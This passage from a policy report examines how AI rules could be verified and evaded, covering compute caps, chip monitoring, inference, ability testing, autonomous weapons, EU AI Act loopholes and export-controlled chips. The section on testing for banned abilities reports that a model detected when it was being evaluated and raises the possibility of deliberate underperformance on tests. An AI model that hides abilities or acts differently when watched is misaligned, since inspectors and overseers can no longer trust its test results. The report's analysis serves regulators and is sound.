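Inspectors could also have developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and check that the result matches the copy at the end. If a developer had lied about 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would expose at least one lie about 95% of the time. These checks would confirm only the run that the developer declared, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time to rule out a second,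 secret run.

A counter inside the chip could provide that account. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant hardware for enforcing such rules would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a treaty signed today could not rely on it before about 2032.

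Hardware that resists every attack may be impossible to build, because a government with a good laboratory can take a chip apart. Ansari argues that this matters less than it seems, since altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical and would leave traces that inspectors could find. A fault secretly built into every chip at the factory would be more serious.

Political objections may block some of these measures before technical problems do. A remote off-switch would give the countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over data centres in other countries, so countries that import their chips have good reason to refuse it.

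### Why inference is harder to monitor

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, usually at one site, for weeks or months. Finished models handle millions of separate requests, many of them sent by other programs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that identity checks on cloud customers work best for a few large customers with long jobs and are harder to apply to these requests.

Monitoring inference is also more intrusive. An inspector can check a training run by counting operations, without looking at anyone's messages, but checking what people use a model for may require reading their requests, including those about their health or their employer's secrets. If a developer has published a model, people can run it on their own computers, where no cloud company sees the requests.

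Ansari examined twenty ways to govern inference, fifteen of which are based on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a government that has strong technical skills and runs the models itself, so they are better suited to policing customers than to verifying a treaty.

Inference also complicates a cap on training, because training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks like ordinary use until the developer adjusts the parameters. An inspector who sees a data centre running inference therefore can't assume that it is serving customers rather than training a model.

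### Finding a banned use

Satellites cannot detect uses of AI such as an employer reading the emotions of staff, so authorities usually hear of such uses from someone affected or from an employee who objects. The authorities can then ask for contracts and records, and visit the premises.

Suppose a worker complains that a call centre scores its staff on how cheerful they sound. The contract may list the feature, the software's settings will show whether it is on, and stored scores would show that managers received them. An ordinary labour inspector could collect most of this evidence without understanding how the model works. The legal question may be harder, for example if the company replies that it only measures fatigue.

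Random inspections could catch some of the cases in which the people affected don't know about the system, but there are many workplaces to inspect. Forty inspectors who each made two visits a week would complete about 4,000 a year. In a country with two million employers, visiting each one once would take them about 500 years.

It is more practical to start with the companies that sell the software, because there are far fewer of them and they have to advertise. Chip tracking has a similar advantage because there are few manufacturers. Checking sellers works less well when an employer builds its own software or instructs a general-purpose chatbot to judge people's moods.

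Some banned uses are visible from outside. Anyone can test a nudifier site by uploading a picture, as Mantzarlis did. A ban on a service offered to the public is therefore easier to check than a ban on something done inside an office, although the operator may be hard to identify. The EU's enforcement record is still too short to show how well its authorities can check either kind of ban.

### Testing for a banned ability

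If nobody has used a banned ability, no victim will complain and an inspector will find no record of its use. Researchers also can't reliably determine a model's abilities from its parameters, so the inspector has to give the model tasks and see whether it succeeds.

Repeated failures can't quite prove that a model lacks an ability, although one success is enough to prove that it has the ability. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. A model with a 0.5% success rate would still succeed about 5,000 times in a million attempts, and a company can run many copies at once.

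Even that calculation assumes that later attempts are made under the same conditions. Someone may phrase the request better or connect the model to better tools, as the two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. A certificate that a model can't do something therefore applies only to the methods the testers tried, and may be out of date within months.

The model may also behave differently during a test. OpenAI's system card (its published safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, describes more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. If a model can detect a test, an inspector who sees it fail a task has to consider whether it lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed.

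Inspectors can reduce doubt about whether a model has a hidden ability by training a copy of it to do the task, since a hidden ability usually appears after much less training than a new one. They need the model's weights to do this, and the weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. If the ability is dangerous, the inspectors would also be deliberately making the copy better at what the law forbids.

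Checking a compute cap has a similar weakness, since failing to find data centres doesn't prove that none exist. But inspectors can estimate how many chips might be missing by comparing the number they have found with the number that factories produced. Testers have no such total for abilities, so they can't estimate how many a test has overlooked.

Inspectors enforcing a ban on possessing a capable model also have to find the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Inspectors have some chance of noticing the months of training that produce such a file, but very little chance of finding a stored copy.

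### Looking inside a weapon

An inspector can see a military drone's camera, radio and explosive charge, but whether the drone is autonomous depends mostly on its software. An update that takes a few minutes might change a drone that waits for a pilot to choose its target into one that chooses its own.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a weapon's approved software and check for it at later visits. A match would show only that the army was using the approved version on the day of the visit. The army could keep another version ready for a war, when it would have the most reason to use it and inspectors would probably have left. To confirm that the approved version was harmless, inspectors would also have to study its code, which might show an enemy how to deceive the weapon.

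Battlefield evidence is not much clearer. A wrecked drone or a video of an attack may show what the drone hit, but rarely whether a person or software chose the target. Even if jamming had cut the radio link, a pilot could have selected the target just before losing contact. Armies could keep sealed records of each order and attack for investigators to open later. A court in the army's own country could use them, but another government would have to trust that they were complete.

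Rules about hardware would be easier to verify. A weapon whose only sensor detects radar signals can't search for people, whatever software it runs, and an inspector can confirm what sensors it has. If negotiators restricted autonomous weapons to sensors of this kind, inspectors could therefore check compliance with part of the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. But the restriction would also rule out many weapons that use cameras to attack tanks, because a camera that can detect a tank can also detect its crew climbing out.

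Limits on how long a weapon may operate have a similar advantage if they depend on the battery or fuel tank. If the limit is in software, an update can remove it.

### What each kind of rule asks of inspectors

The differences are clearest when the rules are side by side.

| Rule | What the inspector sees | When | What the inspected party must reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chips, power use, records of workloads | Before or during training | Location and activity of its data centres | Permanent staff at large sites and a search for hidden ones |
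| Ban on a use | Complaints, contracts, settings, stored results | Usually after the use begins | Business records and access to premises | Investigating a very large number of users |
| Ban on an ability | Test results | During or after training | The model, and perhaps its weights | Expert testers, who must repeat the work as methods improve |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Hardware, software on one day, records of attacks | Before deployment or after an attack | Military code and orders | Access that armies seldom grant |

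A high cap can be extremely intrusive for the few companies and governments that own large data centres, but it hardly affects anyone else. A cap low enough to cover 16 chips would also reach universities, hospitals and small companies, and inspections would become more expensive and less reliable.

A ban on a use costs little to enforce where nobody complains, and an investigator who visits needs to see only one system's records. However, authorities that wait for complaints arrive late. They can still compensate office staff affected by a banned use, but they might be unable to switch off a dangerous system by then.

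Bans on abilities are a poor basis for a treaty on their own, because inspections must be intrusive and evidence of a violation comes late. They are more workable within one country, where a regulator can demand access to a company's models and prosecute employees who lie.

### Whether a ban needs verification

Some bans have been useful without inspectors. The Geneva Protocol on poison gas had none, and neither does the protocol on blinding lasers. The treaty on anti-personnel mines relies mainly on governments' own reports, yet its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Most domestic law also works without routine inspections. The ban on theft is worth having even though the police do not search every house for stolen goods.

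A ban without verification works best when breaches are easy to notice. Landmines injure people and remain in the ground, so campaigners and journalists can find them. Victims of fake nudes find out about them often enough that some of the people who make them can be caught. Emotion recognition is harder to notice, but an employer gains little from it compared with the possible fine.

It also helps if cheating brings only a modest advantage. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they needed mines, though it counts in the treaty's favor that they left openly.

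Advanced AI could offer a much larger advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is somewhat credible because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But the paper notes that an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break it, since its reputation would matter less by then. A government that secretly broke a ban on superintelligence might reason the same way.

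Patell and Guest are more hopeful when governments are uncertain. A rival that doubts whether AI could bring such power, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance. Similarly, an unverified ban on superintelligence could do some good while governments doubt that anyone can build it, by giving employees a clear reason to report a secret project. The ban would be least dependable if a government became convinced that it was about to build superintelligence.

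## Avoiding a rule by relabelling or by staying under the number

A company can obey every word of a rule and still cause the harm that lawmakers wanted to prevent. An inspector will find no violation, so only the people who draft the rule can fix the problem.

### Three responses to the same rule

Suppose a supplier sells European call centres software that scores how cheerful their staff sound, and then the EU bans it. The supplier could respond in three ways:

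- redesign the software so that it records only the length of calls
- relabel the score as "alertness" and change nothing else
- move the business by selling the same software to call centres outside the EU

A regulator can tell redesign, relabelling and relocation apart by comparing what happens to staff before and after the change. Redesign leaves managers knowing nothing about anyone's mood, while relabelling leaves them knowing as much as before. Moving the business protects European staff but not staff elsewhere. A call centre that paid for mood scores is unlikely to pay the same for a list of call lengths, so if every customer renews at the old price, the supplier has probably changed only the name.

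Avoidance is harder to identify under a numerical cap than under a category ban. A developer who planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stops at 9 × 10^24 complies with a cap of 10^25. This is avoidance only if the developer then gets the missing ability in some way that the rule doesn't count. To find out, a regulator would have to measure the model's abilities, and lawmakers chose compute largely so that regulators wouldn't have to.

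### Four ways round a ban

A company can try to avoid a rule by changing a product's stated purpose. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what the supplier writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, shows how much this purpose affects whether a system is high-risk under the Act. Software that analyses documents may be high-risk in a personnel department but low-risk in marketing. A tool that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Removing those characteristics is an honest redesign, but a supplier that advertises its document software for marketing, knowing that personnel departments will buy it, has only relabelled it.

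The emotion ban limits relabelling because it covers use as well as sale. An employer who uses a "fatigue monitor" to read workers' moods breaks the rule whatever the supplier calls the product, so a false label protects the supplier better than the customer. The supplier still runs some risk because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines say providers should not sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way.

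A company can also try to avoid a rule by claiming an exception. The Act exempts systems for national security only if that is their exclusive purpose, so a company that offers remote identification to both the police and the intelligence services must comply. The exception for medical and safety reasons does not require an exclusive purpose. An employer with a real safety reason might therefore be tempted to look at the same scores for other reasons, although the Commission's demand for strict necessity should discourage this.

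A company can also use one exception after another. Most systems that escape a ban through an exception fall into the high-risk tier. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies may then remove their own systems from that tier if they judge that the actual use poses no significant risk. The Act does not allow this for systems that profile individuals, which would include most software that scores staff.

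Several firms can also divide a system between them. One might sell a camera that measures facial movements, and another a program that sorts any measurements into groups. Neither product infers emotions on its own, but an employer could combine them to do so. The employer would then break the ban, but it is less clear whether either supplier would. The Commission would divide responsibility according to "who in the value chain is best placed" to prevent the harm, which is sensible but lets each supplier claim that the other was better placed. Lawmakers could instead treat products that firms design to work together as one system. That would be clearer, though it might make a camera maker responsible for a partner's software.

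Finally, a company can offer a general model and leave the banned use to its customers. Almost any capable chatbot could help somebody do something forbidden, so the law has to distinguish likely misuse from possible misuse. Misuse is likely when a supplier advertises mood reports for managers, but most suppliers will be harder to classify.

### How companies classify their own systems

It is hard to prove that a company has chosen a false label when many companies don't know which label is right. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems using an online questionnaire based on the Act. The researchers watched 11 of them and collected data automatically from the other 67, of whom 21 (31%) had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product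 laws required an outside assessment.

Several of the employees the researchers watched misread Article 5. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. This mistake makes a company too cautious, so it is the opposite of relabelling. Schnitzer and colleagues studied difficulty and confidence rather than accuracy, so their figures don't show how many of the 78 reached the right answer.

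Two German studies give the share of unclear cases, but in both, researchers classified the systems. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) used the draft law and found 18% of systems high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been between 18% and 58%. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the sample size as 106 systems. The unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

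The 2026 study covered 628 startups and applied the final law. Language models sorted the companies' public product descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups (11%). Among the other 559, 142 (25%) had at least one high-risk product, well above the Commission's 2021 expectation that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the Act became clearer, because the samples were so different.

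The appliedAI Institute found no startup offering a prohibited system, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a company with a banned product would probably describe it as something else. The researchers also ignored the exception that lets companies leave the high-risk tier, because there was no guidance on it yet. Once companies classify their own systems, a high-risk share far below 25% would suggest that many German startups are using that exception, rightly or wrongly.

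### Four gaps in compute thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument about labels, but a developer can still look for computation that the rule doesn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four such gaps and propose a fix for each. They examined the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and a California bill that the governor had vetoed. All three used thresholds to trigger requirements, so a developer who exploited a gap would have avoided reporting or testing. Under a cap, the same developer could have built a model that the law was meant to forbid.

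A developer could try to avoid a threshold by stopping training just below it and calling the rest fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. The AI Act counts both stages. The executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counts, and the California bill would have counted it only for models already above its threshold. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

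Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They reason that researchers can't reliably detect a fall of less than about 2% in a model's error. In a well-known set of experiments, error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. They would add up several rounds of fine-tuning, so that a developer couldn't divide the work into small pieces. But a developer could still stop at 14%, and they acknowledge that some methods have brought large improvements in particular tasks with 1% or less.

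Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by reusing an existing model, mainly through distillation (training on another model's output). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can match the existing model's abilities with as little as a tenth of the compute. They suggest that regulators could apply the rules to every model whose "teacher" exceeded the threshold, even if the company never released the teacher. This is simple, but it would subject a small, weak model to the same rules as a giant one. Alternatively, regulators could divide the threshold by ten for models made this way. That assumes the largest estimated saving for every such model, although in one experiment the best distilled models saved only 60%.

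The EU has since taken a more lenient position. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says that developers don't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model. They do have to count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard, so a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public data. This gives a developer close to the threshold a reason to publish its data, which might help other researchers.

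A developer can also expand a trained model by adding new parameters and training the larger result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this uses 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. They would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be safe. The EU guidelines require developers to count the compute behind any parameters they reuse, but don't adjust for the saving. Leaving out that adjustment seems reasonable for now, because much of the evidence comes from small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2.

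Inference is the hardest gap to close. The same authors estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would count the extra inference as the equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If it used 10^14, a regulator would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

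However, the exchange rate differs between subjects, and customers often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the high cost of long answers to discourage some developers.

### When another firm finishes the model

Under the EU guidelines, any later work by the original developer, or by a contractor acting for it, counts as part of the same model. An independent firm that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

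If the firm can't learn or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A firm that crosses this line also takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that it chose a high figure to spare most firms that adapt models. One third is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend for fine-tuning.

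The rule can treat the same work differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and further training takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer does the further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If an independent firm does it, the modification is only 22% of the original compute, so the firm would not normally have a provider's duties. If someone noticed the model, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact.

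The threshold is also inexact because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Chips that fit under the limit

American export controls provide the best-documented case of a company designing products to stay under a limit. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so the company introduced the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it more slowly. In 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100.

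| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia openly and legally designed the H800 to stay within the export limits. Its slower connections made the chip less capable, so this was more than relabelling. But like the treaty cruisers of the 1920s, the H800 met the limits while keeping as much capability as possible in the areas they didn't cover. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, although the controls were supposed to hold back advanced training in China.

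In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test, so a high processing score alone was enough to require a licence. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers combining many smaller chips. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around the new line to make it useful for AI, she would control it the very next day.

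Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new rule's limits. It was much slower at training than the H800, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. The US government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, sixteen months after Raimondo's warning, and agreed to allow sales again that summer.

No change to the processing score in the chip controls would stop a company from moving its activity abroad by renting restricted chips there. Ansari points out that the controls depend on the authorities being able to stop buyers from diverting chips through third countries or renting the same computing power from a cloud company, but provide no means of doing either.

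### What the remedies cost in certainty

Each remedy makes avoidance harder by leaving companies less sure of what they may do.

| Remedy | What it works against | What a company can't know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | False labels | How a regulator will see its product |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Arrangements made only to escape a rule | Whether a regulator will believe its reasons |
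| Adding up related work | Training divided into stages or among firms | Which work is related, and how much compute others used |
| Power to update | Products and methods that nobody foresaw | How long its product will stay legal |

A purpose test is easier to apply when a numerical threshold settles most cases and only the unusual ones need an argument. Under the EU guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, and a smaller model qualifies if its abilities are unusually broad.

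Anti-circumvention clauses forbid people from arranging their affairs to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers the largest online platforms, identified partly by their number of users, and forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the user thresholds. The AI Act seems to have no general clause of this kind. Such a clause would help against firms that divide a banned system between them only to escape the ban. It would help less when there is an innocent explanation, since a developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may have run out of money.

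A clause against evasion may also fail to stop companies from designing products to fall just below a limit. American export rules already prohibited deals intended to evade them, but they allowed the A800 chip. To forbid chips like it, lawmakers would have to say that a product just below the limit can be illegal, and manufacturers could then no longer rely on the limit to know what they may sell.

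Adding up related work probably reduces certainty the least, because lawmakers can set the counting method in advance. But a firm may need figures from a competitor. The EU's substitute figures are a good answer, since a firm can use them when it can't learn the original compute.

A power to update is the only one of these remedies that can deal with methods nobody has thought of, provided the regulator uses it. The Commission can update the 10^25 threshold and add other tests of ability, but had not committed to an update by April 2026. Bertuzzi asks how well such adaptability fits with legal predictability. Sudden changes can also be expensive. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments when the licence requirement arrived. Advance notice would have reduced the loss, but also given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

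Uncertainty about whether a rule applies is easier to accept with a trigger than with a ban or a cap. A developer unsure about a trigger can do the testing anyway, but one unsure about a ban may have to abandon the product. Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty. The AI Act lets the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP argue that it poses no systemic risk, though the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The nearest equivalent for the bans is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under an authority's supervision. Small companies get priority access, but a sandbox can take only a few products at a time.
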